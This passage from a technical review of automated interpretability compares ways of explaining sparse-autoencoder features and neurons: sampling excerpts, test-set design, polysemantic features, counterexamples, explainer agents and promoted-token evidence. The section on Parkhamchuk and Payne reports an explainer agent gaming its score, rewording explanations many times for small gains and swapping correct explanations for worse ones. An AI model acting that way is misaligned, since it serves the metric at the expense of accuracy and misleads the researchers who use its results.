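| "things going badly wrong" | 0.88 | 0.88 |

"Volcanic eruptions" has high precision but low coverage (recall), since it fits only four of the 16 active excerpts. The broad explanation covers all 16 but has very low precision. If one excerpt in 1,000 activates the feature, and a quarter of the others also describe something going badly wrong, only about one in 250 excerpts that fit the explanation will activate the feature. The score of 0.88 doesn't reflect this, because half the test excerpts are active.

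The test from Paulo and colleagues therefore favours wide samples, because its active excerpts come from the same range as the examples in those samples, and its random inactive excerpts rarely reveal that an explanation is too broad. If the inactive excerpts closely resembled the active ones, the gap between quantile and top examples might shrink or reverse.

No test set is neutral, because building one means choosing how much weak activity should count. In the example, "volcanic eruptions" covers 25% of the active excerpts but 56% of the peak activation. The 25% matters more to someone who wants to know when the feature is active at all, and the 56% to someone who cares about its strongest effects.

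Research on image models suggests that the strongest inputs can leave out much of what a neuron does. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) estimated that a neuron's 100 most activating images, 0.2% of the dataset, accounted on average for only 1.5% of its impact. The share would probably be larger for an SAE feature, which is inactive on most inputs. EleutherAI found that weak activations tend to have less to do with the "true" feature, especially in smaller SAEs, so they may also be less informative.

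A fairer comparison would write explanations from both top and wide samples, then test each explanation on strongly and weakly activating excerpts. It would report accuracy separately for each band of activation strength, for random inactive excerpts, and for closely related inactive excerpts. A sampling method would have a real advantage if its explanations scored higher even on the test set usually used for the other method.

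Delisle and Tan use part of this design. They take explanation and test excerpts from separate sets of articles, of about 500,000 tokens each, so the explainer never sees a sentence from a test article. They also test on active excerpts from each quarter of the activation range. But they give the explainer only one kind of sample, so their results can't show which kind is best.

Testing across the whole range can be expensive if people do the judging. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used importance sampling to choose which images human raters should see when judging explanations of vision neurons. They estimate that this cost about 30 times less than choosing images uniformly. The general method is to draw informative cases more often and then reduce their weight to compensate:

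$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_j)}{q(x_j)}\,s(x_j)$$

Here *s(x_j)* is the result for input *x_j*, *p(x_j)* is the chance of drawing that input under uniform sampling, and *q(x_j)* is the chance of drawing it under the method used. An input drawn four times as often as under uniform sampling therefore counts a quarter as much. SAEBench also draws some test excerpts by activation, but its score is the uncorrected share of correct answers.

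### What recent pipelines use

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes sampling across the activation range as typical. Kim and colleagues sample this way, collecting five excerpts from each of four quantiles per feature. But *Shaped SAEs* (2026) takes both its explanation and test excerpts from a feature's top-activating windows, so its scores provide little information about weaker activity.

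| Pipeline | Examples for the explainer |
|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | 5 strongest |
| Bricken and colleagues | 49 from different quantiles |
| Paulo and colleagues | 40 from different quantiles |
| SAEBench | 10 strongest and 5 importance-weighted |
| Delisle and Tan | up to 10 strongest and 5 from each quarter |
| *Shaped SAEs* | 12 from the top-activating windows |

A mixture of strong and weak excerpts is a sensible compromise, since the strongest make the main pattern easier to see and the weaker ones show how far it extends. Putting the two groups under separate headings or showing activation values would probably help, because highlighting alone would make them look equally important. None of these pipelines tests whether labelling the groups improves explanations.

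### How many examples, and from which corpus?

Paulo and colleagues also varied the number of examples. The last two columns below give the chance that a random sample includes at least one example of a meaning found in 10% or 2% of a feature's active excerpts. These chances are calculations, not experimental results.

| Examples shown | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Includes a 10% meaning | Includes a 2% meaning |
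|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 65% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 88% | 33% |
| 40 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 99% | 55% |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 | >99% | 70% |

Scores stopped improving at 40 examples, and the drop of 0.01 at 60 is small enough to be chance. Forty examples almost certainly include every common meaning, and a rare one hardly affects the score. Llama 3.1 70B may also have had trouble using more examples, so a stronger model might benefit from 60 or more.

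Choosing a better range of examples can matter as much as adding more. Explanations based on ten examples sampled from quantiles, as in the standard pipeline, had the same median fuzzing score (0.73) as explanations based on 40 top examples, and their detection score was only 0.01 lower.

With small samples, the results also depend on which examples happen to be drawn. When van der Ben and colleagues repeatedly drew ten excerpts from each feature's strongest 100, the scores for individual features were unstable, as described earlier. The explanations stayed similar by standard text-similarity measures, so comparing them wouldn't have revealed the instability. The team recommends reporting how many examples the explainer saw and how the researchers selected them, for instance "top-10 from a pool of 100".

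In Paulo and colleagues' test, the choice of corpus had only a small effect on scores. Switching from RedPajama-v2 to the Pile raised the median embedding score from 0.67 to 0.69, and the detection score rose by the same amount. They conclude that features active in both corpora are about equally interpretable in either.

The corpus has more influence on which features researchers can explain at all. About 30% of the features in the larger Gemma SAE were active no more than 200 times in ten million tokens of RedPajama-v2, compared with 15% on the Pile. Many of these features may not have the 140 active excerpts needed to write an explanation from 40 and test it on 100 others.

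Smaller corpora leave even fewer excerpts to choose from. Van der Ben and colleagues used 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each corpus. On the Pile, 258 of the sampled Pythia-160M features were active at least once, but only 143 had at least ten active excerpts. For a feature with 12 active excerpts, the top ten and a random ten would share at least eight.

The corpus also limits what an explanation can mention. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists general web text, chat logs and physics papers among the corpora used. A feature that responds to both particle collisions and car crashes might look like a physics feature if all the excerpts came from physics papers, and taking more excerpts from those papers wouldn't correct that.

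### Features with several meanings

The strongest examples can be especially misleading when a neuron or feature has several unrelated meanings. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If Korean text produced the highest activations, a top-k sample might contain nothing else. A wider sample would probably include all four, but the explainer would have to separate them or look for something they had in common.

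One solution is to group the excerpts and explain each group separately. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) grouped activations in image models by strength and found that the lowest and highest ranges tended to get different kinds of explanation. Grouping by strength works if each meaning has its own range, but two meanings can produce equally strong activations.

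*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) groups excerpts by meaning before labeling them. PRISM takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% by average activation, converts them to embeddings, and sorts them into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro then labels each cluster from its 20 strongest excerpts. OpenAI had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's labels for it included quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

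To test a label, Gemini writes ten texts that fit it. The AUC is the chance that one of these texts activates the neuron or feature more than a control text does. For GPT-2 XL, the comparison column uses OpenAI's explanations; for the other models, it uses explanations from a method that also uses evidence about outputs.

| Neurons or features | Best of five labels | Average of five | Earlier single explanation |
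|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Comparing the best of five labels with a single explanation is unfair, because the best of five benefits from luck. For GPT-2 XL neurons, labels that belonged to other neurons scored 0.52 on average, but the best of five still scored 0.65. The real labels' 0.85 is well above that, so grouping does seem to find at least one good description for these neurons. Grouping shows no sign of an advantage for SAE features, which makes sense if SAEs have already separated most of the meanings.

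The AUC also doesn't measure whether the five labels together cover everything that activates a neuron, though better coverage is the main reason to have more than one label. A coverage test would count how many fresh active excerpts fit at least one label. It would also need closely related inactive excerpts, because five labels are more likely than one to match text by accident.

The PRISM paper also varied the range from which excerpts were taken. The best label averaged 0.85 whether the excerpts came from the top 1% or the top 25%. With excerpts from the bottom quarter, it averaged 0.69, little better than the 0.65 for mismatched labels. These percentages cover all excerpts, including those with little or no activity, so the bottom quarter isn't comparable to the weak active excerpts in Paulo and colleagues' test. PRISM takes about nine minutes per feature on one GPU, so labelling all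 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that way would take nearly eight years.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) groups pieces of draft explanations instead of excerpts. GPT-4o writes several broad explanations from a neuron's top-activating examples, then splits them into single conditions, such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". A clustering program groups similar conditions and keeps one from each group. GPT-4o then rewrites each remaining condition in up to five rounds of eight candidates and keeps the version with the highest simulation score.

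This can clarify a muddled explanation, but it can't recover a meaning that is missing from the top examples. It can also drop a meaning that those examples contain. For one Llama neuron, the first draft was about calculation, and splitting it produced two conditions about words such as "Calculate" and "Compute". Neither condition appears in the six final explanations, which are all about symbols, comments and faulty or unfinished code.

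The final explanations may also overlap. A method based on the work of Choi and colleagues described another neuron as responding to particular US cities, including Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. NeuronScope gave it three explanations: the token "Rolla", towns known for notable institutions, and the names of populated places worldwide. These look more like one meaning at three levels of breadth. Such overlap could inflate the average number of meanings per neuron, which Liu and colleagues report as about five for Llama 3.1 8B and just over two for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

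NeuronScope's rewriting step raised average scores by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. Some of this gain could be luck, since a simulation score is used both to select the winning candidate and to measure the improvement. The numerical comparison is only with NeuronScope without the rewriting step, so it supports rewriting explanations in response to scores but doesn't show whether separating the meanings helped.

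*Circuit Insights* samples from the whole activation range and groups excerpts by the internal computation that activated the feature. This could separate excerpts that look similar but activate the feature for different reasons, which grouping by text might miss. The groups still depend on a setting for how similar two excerpts must be. For one feature, excerpts that fell outside both main groups at a setting of 0.7 joined a group at 0.8, so the setting can affect how many meanings an explainer describes.

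## Do counterexamples make explanations more precise?

A feature's active excerpts show only where it fires, no matter how widely a researcher samples them. Adding text where the feature doesn't fire has corrected some explanations that were far too broad. It is less certain whether this improves explanations on average, because nearly every experiment that adds such text also changes something else.

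### What active excerpts can't rule out

In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a feature of the language model Qwen3-4B that a standard prompt had labelled as English negative contractions using "n't". The feature responds to "can't", but it didn't activate when they ran text with "won't" and "don't" through the model.

Every excerpt containing "can't" fits both explanations, as well as the explanation "English text". If an explanation covers everything a feature responds to, no active excerpt will contradict it, no matter how much other text it covers.

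Active excerpts give indirect evidence of what a feature doesn't respond to. Suppose a fifth of the negative contractions in a corpus are "can't". If the feature responded equally to all of them, the chance that ten random active excerpts would all contain "can't" is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. An explainer that noticed that they all did could narrow its explanation. But this works only with random excerpts. The ten strongest could all contain "can't" because the feature responds to every negative contraction and to "can't" most strongly. An excerpt with "don't" and an activation of zero is much more direct evidence.

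Highlighted excerpts already contain a little of this evidence, since the feature was inactive or weak on every unmarked token. For example, an active excerpt might include an unmarked "won't". But for most features, a few dozen short excerpts probably don't include near misses like this.

### Where inactive text comes from

There are several ways to find inactive text, and they rule out different mistakes. These invented examples are for the "can't" feature:

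| Source | Example | Explanation it argues against |
|---|---|---|
| Random inactive text | "Mortgage rates rose in March" | "English text" |
| Hard negative from the corpus | "They don't open on Sundays" | "negative contractions" |
| Text that activates a similar feature | "I cannot attend" | "statements that something is impossible" |
| Sentence written to test a draft | "She won't be late" | whatever the draft says |

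A researcher can collect the first three kinds before there is an explanation and include them in the original prompt. To write counterexamples, the researcher needs a draft explanation first, then another run of the subject model and another prompt. But written counterexamples can test cases that are too rare to find in a corpus. They can also show that an explanation is too narrow, if a sentence it rules out still activates the feature. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write counterexamples to claims that particular features represent reasoning, in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*.

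In 2024, EleutherAI planned to use similar features to make explanations more precise, but was doubtful about asking a model to write counterexamples, because models weren't good at producing text that almost contains a concept. Models seem to have improved since then. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), agents had to find the feature for a given concept, such as Portuguese text. Agents built on Sol, Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 wrote contrasting texts, including Spanish ones, and chose features that were barely active or inactive on those texts.

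Inactive excerpts are also hard to render because they contain nothing to highlight. If an explainer is given "They don't open on Sundays" under the heading "inactive", nothing indicates that "don't" is the important word. The software could mark "n't" and give its activation as zero, but it would first have to identify "n't" as the near miss. A token–value list shows that zero, but it also shows a zero for every other word in the sentence.

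### OpenAI's revision loop

Counterexamples were already part of the GPT-2 XL project in 2023. The credits in the paper by Bills and colleagues say that one researcher, Leo Gao, discovered a "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice that explanations were overly broad. The project's remedy was a loop:

1. GPT-4 writes an explanation from the neuron's active excerpts.
2. GPT-4 reads the explanation and writes possible counterexamples.
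3. GPT-2 XL processes the new sentences, and the software records the neuron's real activations.
4. GPT-4 revises the explanation in light of those activations.

If the draft were "negative contractions", the second step might produce "She won't be late" and "We can't find it". If their activations were 0 and 8 respectively, the fourth step might narrow the draft to "can't".

OpenAI reported that revising explanations this way increased their scores, though it gave no figure in its announcement. The paper's credits also list "crucial investigations into negative finding" in the revision work, so some of those experiments may have been disappointing.

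Explanations may score higher after revision because the explainer got a second attempt or more text to read, rather than because the counterexamples helped. Separating these effects would require two control groups, one in which the explainer revises with no new evidence and one in which it revises using the same amount of ordinary text.

The NeuronScope experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that the first control matters a great deal. Their rewriting step uses no counterexamples, yet it raised the average simulation score from 0.452 to 0.550 in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. Some of that gain may be due to chance, but chance would also raise the scores of a loop that uses counterexamples.

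Simulation's leniency towards broad explanations could also hide a real improvement, such as a change from "negative contractions" to "can't".

### Similar images that don't activate the neuron

The most detailed comparison of explanations written with and without inactive examples is for image models. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, pair each strongly activating image with a similar one that activates the neuron only weakly. They measure similarity with CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in the same space. For an active image *x⁺*, the contrasting image is

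$$x^- = \underset{x:\; a(x) < \mu}{\arg\max}\; \langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x) \rangle$$

Here *φ(x)* is an image's vector, *a(x)* is the neuron's activation on it, and *μ* is the neuron's average activation. So they take the most similar image on which the neuron's activation is below average.

A vision-language model then writes the explanations. In one version of the prompt, it is given nine active images and lists three concepts they share. In the other, it is also given the nine contrasting images and lists concepts that are present in the first set but absent from the second.

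Bouanani and colleagues tested this on the 200 SAE features with the highest average activation in a CLIP model. Adding contrasting images raised the average number of distinct labels from 390 to 529 out of 600. Labels also became slightly longer, going from 10.7 to 13.1 characters. For five of the six explainers, the new labels were significantly better at predicting activations on real images. The largest improvement was over 18%, for the 38-billion-parameter InternVL3.

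A second experiment is more informative, because more varied labels aren't necessarily more accurate. For 200 units in each of four networks, an automatic method chose the best label from a fixed vocabulary, with or without labels from the vision-language model. An image generator then made pictures of the chosen label, and the researchers measured how strongly those pictures activated the unit. The table gives the average activation as a percentage of the unit's maximum.

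| Network | Fixed vocabulary only | Plus labels from active images | Plus labels from active and contrasting images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 37.1 | 41.4 | 41.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 34.4 | 39.1 | 41.2 |
| SAE, Top-K | 57.2 | 59.9 | 62.0 |
| SAE, standard | 34.7 | 35.2 | 35.3 |

Every column uses the same method to choose a label, so the last two differ only in the generated labels available. Contrasting images added about two points in two of the networks and almost nothing in the others. The overall difference is statistically significant, but asking a vision-language model for labels mattered more than showing it the contrasting images.

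Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the counterexamples. The second prompt has twice as many images and different instructions, and asking for something distinctive could produce more specific labels by itself. A prompt with nine random inactive images and the same instructions would have been a useful control.

Bouanani and colleagues also use contrasting images when choosing among finished labels. They subtract from each active image's vector the part that it shares with its partner:

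$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\, \langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-) \rangle\, \phi(x^-)$$

*γ* ranges from 0, which ignores the contrasting image, to 1, which removes everything along its direction. The method then chooses the label closest to the result. For ResNet-50, the labels improved steadily as *γ* rose to 1, while for the Top-K SAE they were best at 0.9. Because only *γ* changes, this is good evidence that the contrasting images contain useful information, though no language model reads them at this stage.

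The method works well when something irrelevant keeps appearing beside the real concept. The other methods labelled one feature "spider" or "garden spider" because nearly all the images that activated it most strongly contained a spider. The contrasting images showed insects and spiders without webs, and subtracting them gave the label "spider web", which activated the feature much more strongly.

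Subtracting the contrasting images can also remove too much. For an elephant feature, these images showed other animals in the same habitat. Full subtraction removed most of what they had in common with elephants, including being an animal, and the method chose the label "elephant tree", a plant. At *γ* = 0.5, it chose "African elephant". A set of skin-lesion images had a similar problem because the average similarity between active and contrasting images was 0.96. Full subtraction did worse than every other method tested at choosing among the eight diagnostic classes.

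### Would this work for text?

Bouanani and colleagues mention text only as a possible extension. Good pairs could be harder to find in text, because text embeddings mostly capture meaning. The closest match to "We can't find the keys" might be "We have lost the keys", which would not show whether the feature responds to other contractions. For features that respond to particular words, inactive excerpts with similar tokens would probably work better.

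The image experiments also give each unit one activation per image, so they don't need to show which token was the near miss. The features with the highest average activation may be easier to explain than rare ones, for which the corpus might contain no close negatives.

For language models, *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) searches for inactive sentences that closely resemble active ones. These sentences were better at exposing mistakes in explanations. But the paper attributes the improvement in the explanations themselves to a structured format and a method that revises explanations in a branching tree, so it isn't clear how much an explainer gains from seeing the inactive sentences.

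A direct test would use the same features, initial active excerpts, instructions and explainer in three prompts. One prompt would add hard negatives, another random inactive text, and the third more active excerpts, with all three additions the same length. If only the hard negatives improved the explanations, the extra length couldn't be the reason.

### Agents that try to break their own explanations

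An agent can choose its next piece of evidence after seeing the last one. MAIA, an early agent for image models, gave GPT-4V tools to retrieve the images that most strongly activate a neuron, generate new images and edit existing ones. Editing is particularly useful because the agent can replace a dog with a cat without changing the park behind it. According to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability*, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's explanations of artificial neurons to those of a one-step method, and marginally preferred them to those written by people. MAIA's main test on real neurons was easier, since it compared images that fitted an explanation with generic, unrelated ones.

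SAGE, from Han and colleagues, applies the same idea to language models. GPT-5 proposes four explanations from a feature's ten strongest excerpts, writes test sentences, reads the resulting activations, and accepts, rejects or revises each explanation. For a Gemma feature active on thread-locking code, GPT-5 tested the sentence "He turned the lock on the door". The feature's activation stayed at its baseline, so the final explanation specifies code and excludes ordinary uses of "lock".

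Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-step method, using GPT-5 for both, on ten features per layer from four layers in each of three models. In one test, a language model wrote sentences from an explanation. A sentence counted as a success if the feature's activation on it exceeded half the maximum in the original ten excerpts. Averaged over the 12 layers, the success rate was 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method and 0.59 for SAGE, while the simulation score differed less, at 0.64 for Neuronpedia's method and 0.71 for SAGE.

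The first test suits SAGE because SAGE works by writing sentences and checking whether they activate the feature. The test is also easier to pass when an explanation names exact trigger words. Still, the improvement is large, and text written from the one-step explanations usually failed to activate the feature strongly. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from counterexamples, because SAGE also has more explanations to choose from, several rounds of revision, and many test sentences that are supposed to activate the feature.

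Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, use counterexamples for every explanation. Their agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched ones that shouldn't, then revises the explanation up to four times. One feature's original label was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The revised labels were much more useful because they all described the text as informal French.

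Their headline result is less convincing. They ranked the original explanation against the revised ones on seven measures and counted how often a revised one came first:

| Explainer | Features | A revised explanation ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83.3% |

If four revised explanations and one original were ranked at random, a revised one would come first 80% of the time. This figure would be lower with fewer revisions, or if the revisions were so alike that their scores rose and fell together. Still, the win rates alone don't establish that revision helped. A much fairer test would compare the original with only the final revision, on texts written for neither of them.

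Good test sentences also don't help if the agent misreads the results. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, an agent built on GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature for clinical symptoms and sensibly wrote controls about medical bureaucracy. The feature it submitted still activated at 70.25 on a patient history that mentioned no symptoms.

### An agent against Delphi

In a 2026 LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared an agent with Delphi. They had first checked Delphi's explanations of 50 Gemma 2 2B features and judged 19 inadequate, including seven that were too broad or too narrow. Their agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could inspect excerpts of any activation strength and write four kinds of test: sentences that should activate the feature, sentences that shouldn't, matched pairs with one difference, and edge cases meant to disprove the current explanation. For example, sentences about music videos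 showed that one feature responded to recorded evidence and not to every mention of "video".

They then scored three sets of explanations for 27 features. Interpretability researchers wrote the human explanations using Neuronpedia's tools, which also let them test their own prompts.

| Explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Features with the highest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 13 |
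| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 13 |
| Human | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 1 |

The agent did no better than a single prompt. Each won on 13 of the 27 features, and with so few features, the small difference in averages could easily be chance.

The scores for the human explanations suggest a problem with the scoring. For one feature, Delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human explanation covered "so far" as well as "thus far" and "to date", but scored 59%. Read literally, it fits every excerpt that Delphi's explanation fits. The additions could cause mistakes only on text containing "thus far" or "to date", which is rare in random excerpts. The scorer, also Claude Haiku 4.5, most likely misapplied the longer explanation.

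Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent could check its score as it worked, and it learned to optimize for that score. In one run, it reworded an explanation 45 times for a 2% gain without gathering any more evidence. In several other runs, it found a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both Delphi and the agent. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence against counterexamples. If the inactive test excerpts were random, as in Delphi's usual tests, learning that "video" was too broad would do little to raise an agent's score.

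### When negatives mislead

Adding inactive excerpts to an ordinary prompt is cheap, since forty more excerpts of 32 tokens would only double the evidence in Delphi's prompt, to 2,560 tokens. Parkhamchuk and Payne paid between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature to use agents, so a million features would cost at least $390,000, compared with the $200 estimated for Delphi's single prompts. Agents therefore make sense only for features that matter to a particular investigation.

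Mislabelled negatives are a more serious problem. SAGE counts a sentence as a failure if it reaches less than half of the top activation, so a failure can still activate the feature. Below-average activations in the image experiments aren't necessarily zero either. The invented disaster feature from earlier peaks at 10 on eruptions and at 4 on one of the excerpts about earthquakes and floods. If that second excerpt were labelled "inactive", an explainer might wrongly write "volcanic eruptions, but not other natural disasters". For SAE features, researchers can avoid this by using only excerpts with an activation of exactly zero as negatives. Neurons are rarely at zero, so it would be safer to show the value than to call the excerpt inactive.

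Even correct exclusions can make an explanation hard to use. One of SAGE's explanations says that a feature responds to "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", then excludes plurals, other cities ending in "-stadt", and near misses such as "Amsterdam" and "hamster". These exclusions mostly record what the agent happened to test. Another explanation says that a feature responds to "amnesty" but not "Amnesty International". That exclusion is useful because a reader would otherwise expect the feature to fire on both. Researchers could probably keep most of the benefit of counterexamples by asking for a short description of what the active examples have in common and allowing an exclusion only where a reader would otherwise wrongly expect the feature to fire.

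## Does evidence about outputs or context help, and for which features?

Excerpts and counterexamples show when a feature is active, but not how it changes the model's output. For some features, that effect is much easier to describe than the text that triggers it, and evidence about outputs can correct an otherwise poor explanation. For others, this evidence mostly repeats what the excerpts already show. Most of the usual scores would not detect an improvement in either case, because they test only how well an explanation predicts when a feature is active.

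### Tokens, contexts and effects

A feature may respond to one particular token or to a wider context, or it may mainly push the model towards certain words. These four features each need different evidence:

| Where the feature is active | Where the pattern is | Evidence that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| on the word "primary" | the active token | the highlighted token |
| on the slash in "coffee/tea" | the surrounding words | a few tokens on each side |
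| just before an 8 | the next token | a list of the tokens that follow each peak |
| on assorted function words and punctuation | the model's output | promoted tokens such as "her", "she" and "herself" |

The last feature comes from EleutherAI's 2024 work on a small Pythia model. Llama 3 70B's first explanation was only "various function words and punctuation marks". When it was given the tokens the feature promotes, it added pronouns for a female subject. EleutherAI calls this an output feature, but warns that the line between input and output features is blurry.

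Features that respond to a single token are easy to test for. EleutherAI put the token among 19 random ones and checked whether the feature still activated. A substantial share of features in GPT-2's early layers still activated. An explainer needs little more than the highlighted word to describe these features, and a long excerpt mainly gives it more chances to find a false pattern.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the excerpts altogether. They fed vocabulary tokens to Gemma 2 2B one at a time, preceded only by a start marker, and recorded which ones activated each of 100 features. An explainer wrote labels from these lists, and a second set of labels started from Neuronpedia's excerpts. The score combined how often sentences that fitted the label activated the feature with how often near misses left it inactive. The single-token labels scored 72.7% and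 the excerpt-based ones 82.1%. After an agent revised both sets, the scores rose to 88.5% and 91.4%, narrowing the gap. Context clearly helps, but many features can be recognised without it.

### How to compute promoted tokens

To choose its next token, a language model compares its final internal state with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. These vectors are the rows of the unembedding matrix *W_U*. Making the same comparison with a feature's direction *d_i* gives every token a score:

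$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before this last step. The tokens with the highest scores in *w* are the promoted tokens, and those with the lowest are the suppressed tokens.

Suppose the internal state has only two dimensions. A feature's direction, after rescaling, is (3, 1), and the vectors for "hair", "wig" and "bank" are (2, 1), (2, 0) and (−1, 2). The scores are then 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 for "hair", 6 for "wig" and −1 for "bank". An explainer given the top two tokens, "hair" and "wig", would have a good idea of what the feature does without seeing any text.

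However, the calculation leaves out the layers between the feature and the output, which can change the effect completely. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give an example from layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model. The feature's top five promoted tokens are all versions of "primary", so an explainer might reasonably write "makes the model say 'primary'". But the feature is active on the word "primary", and when Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model mostly repeated "school", as if continuing from the word "primary".

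A feature in layer 22 promoted versions of "hair", though the tokens on which it was most active were not versions of that word. Amplifying the feature by the right amount had the effect its promoted tokens suggested, producing a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

Arad and colleagues measured both patterns in 6,800 features from two Gemma 2 models. Their input score is the share of a feature's most active tokens that are also among its top 20 promoted tokens. Their output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens in the model's next-token predictions after "In my experience,". Input scores were high in the first half of the layers, and output scores were high in the last third. Few features scored high on both.

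A list of promoted tokens often just repeats the highlighted words in early layers and is more likely to add information in late layers. Both scores were low in the middle layers. Features that depend on context could easily be in those layers, since a feature for "text about tourism" might be active on hundreds of different words and have no direct link to any particular output.

The lists are also noisy. *Circuit Insights* gives its explainer the promoted and suppressed tokens along with the most important input tokens, and warns it in the prompt that the output lists may include unrelated terms, symbols or programming jargon. It would be hard to write a useful label for one feature on Neuronpedia from its promoted tokens, which include "aram", "ekeeping", "spotless" and several fragments of words in other languages.

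### Excerpts, promoted tokens or both?

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) provides the main comparison. GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions from three kinds of evidence. The first was the usual top-activating excerpts, and the second was the 50 most promoted and 50 most suppressed tokens, computed as above. For the third, the researchers amplified the feature while the model under study processed 32 short passages, then listed the tokens whose scores changed most. This method takes the later layers into account.

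They tested each description in two ways. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. A description passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers amplified or suppressed the feature at four strengths while the model continued three prompts, producing 12 texts. They did the same with two other features, and a judge had to pick which of the three sets matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

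The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed each test, with the input test first and the output test second. The margins of error are 1 to 3 points.

| Evidence | Llama 3.1 8B, MLP layers | GPT-2 Small, residual stream | GPT-2 Small, MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts | 56 / 50 | 44 / 44 | 40 / 34 |
| Promoted and suppressed tokens | 20 / 48 | 24 / 43 | 6 / 38 |
| Tokens changed by amplifying | 25 / 53 | 25 / 43 | 6 / 37 |
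| Excerpts plus promoted and suppressed tokens | 62 / 46 | 60 / 47 | 51 / 38 |
| All three in one prompt | 63 / 52 | 60 / 47 | 50 / 37 |
| All three descriptions joined together | 39 / 56 | 42 / 47 | 24 / 37 |

These are all SAE features. The MLP layers contain the neurons, and the residual stream is the running internal state to which each layer adds its results.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that excerpts are better for describing a feature's inputs, output evidence is better for describing its effects, and combining them is best for both. The table strongly supports the first conclusion. Output evidence has a much weaker advantage on effects in the table, with differences of a few points in either direction. Its advantage was larger for other features in the study, especially those from Gemma 2. No method does much better than guessing on GPT-2's MLP features.

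Combining excerpts with promoted tokens gives a surprisingly large advantage on the input test. For GPT-2's residual stream, descriptions passed 44% of the time when written from excerpts alone, 24% from promoted tokens alone, and 60% from both. Some of that advantage may come from the prompt, because the excerpt-only descriptions for SAE features were existing ones from Neuronpedia, while the combined ones came from a new prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suspect that longer descriptions do better on this test, because they give Gemini more words to try and only one has to activate the feature. The comparison lacks a control that uses the new prompt with excerpts alone.

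The input test is also lenient, since the five unrelated sentences can't show that a description is too broad. Its pass rates aren't directly comparable between features and neurons. An SAE feature is often at zero on all ten sentences, which counts as a failure, while a neuron is rarely at exactly zero, so even a useless description should pass about half the time. This may be why excerpt-based descriptions of Llama 3.1 neurons passed 86% of the time.

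Joining the finished descriptions gave the best output result for Llama, at 56%, but scored 17 points lower on the input test than excerpts alone. Gemini had to write sentences from a description that mixed triggers and effects without labeling which was which. The output evidence was also ambiguous because the researchers didn't separate what a feature promotes from what it suppresses, so "concepts related to war" could mean either.

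Output evidence is available even for features that have no excerpts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma 2 2B features that Neuronpedia lists as never active and built test prompts from the features' output tokens and descriptions. These prompts activated 62% of the residual stream features and 9% of the MLP features. In nearly three quarters of the successful cases, a start marker and a single token were enough. They also estimate that describing every MLP feature of Gemma 2 2B takes about 140 times less computation from promoted tokens than from excerpts.

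### One label or two?

A single label can hide a difference between what activates a feature and what the feature promotes in the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report a feature that activates on text about business competition and promotes the idea of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war", so a label that covered only its inputs or only its effects would be incomplete.

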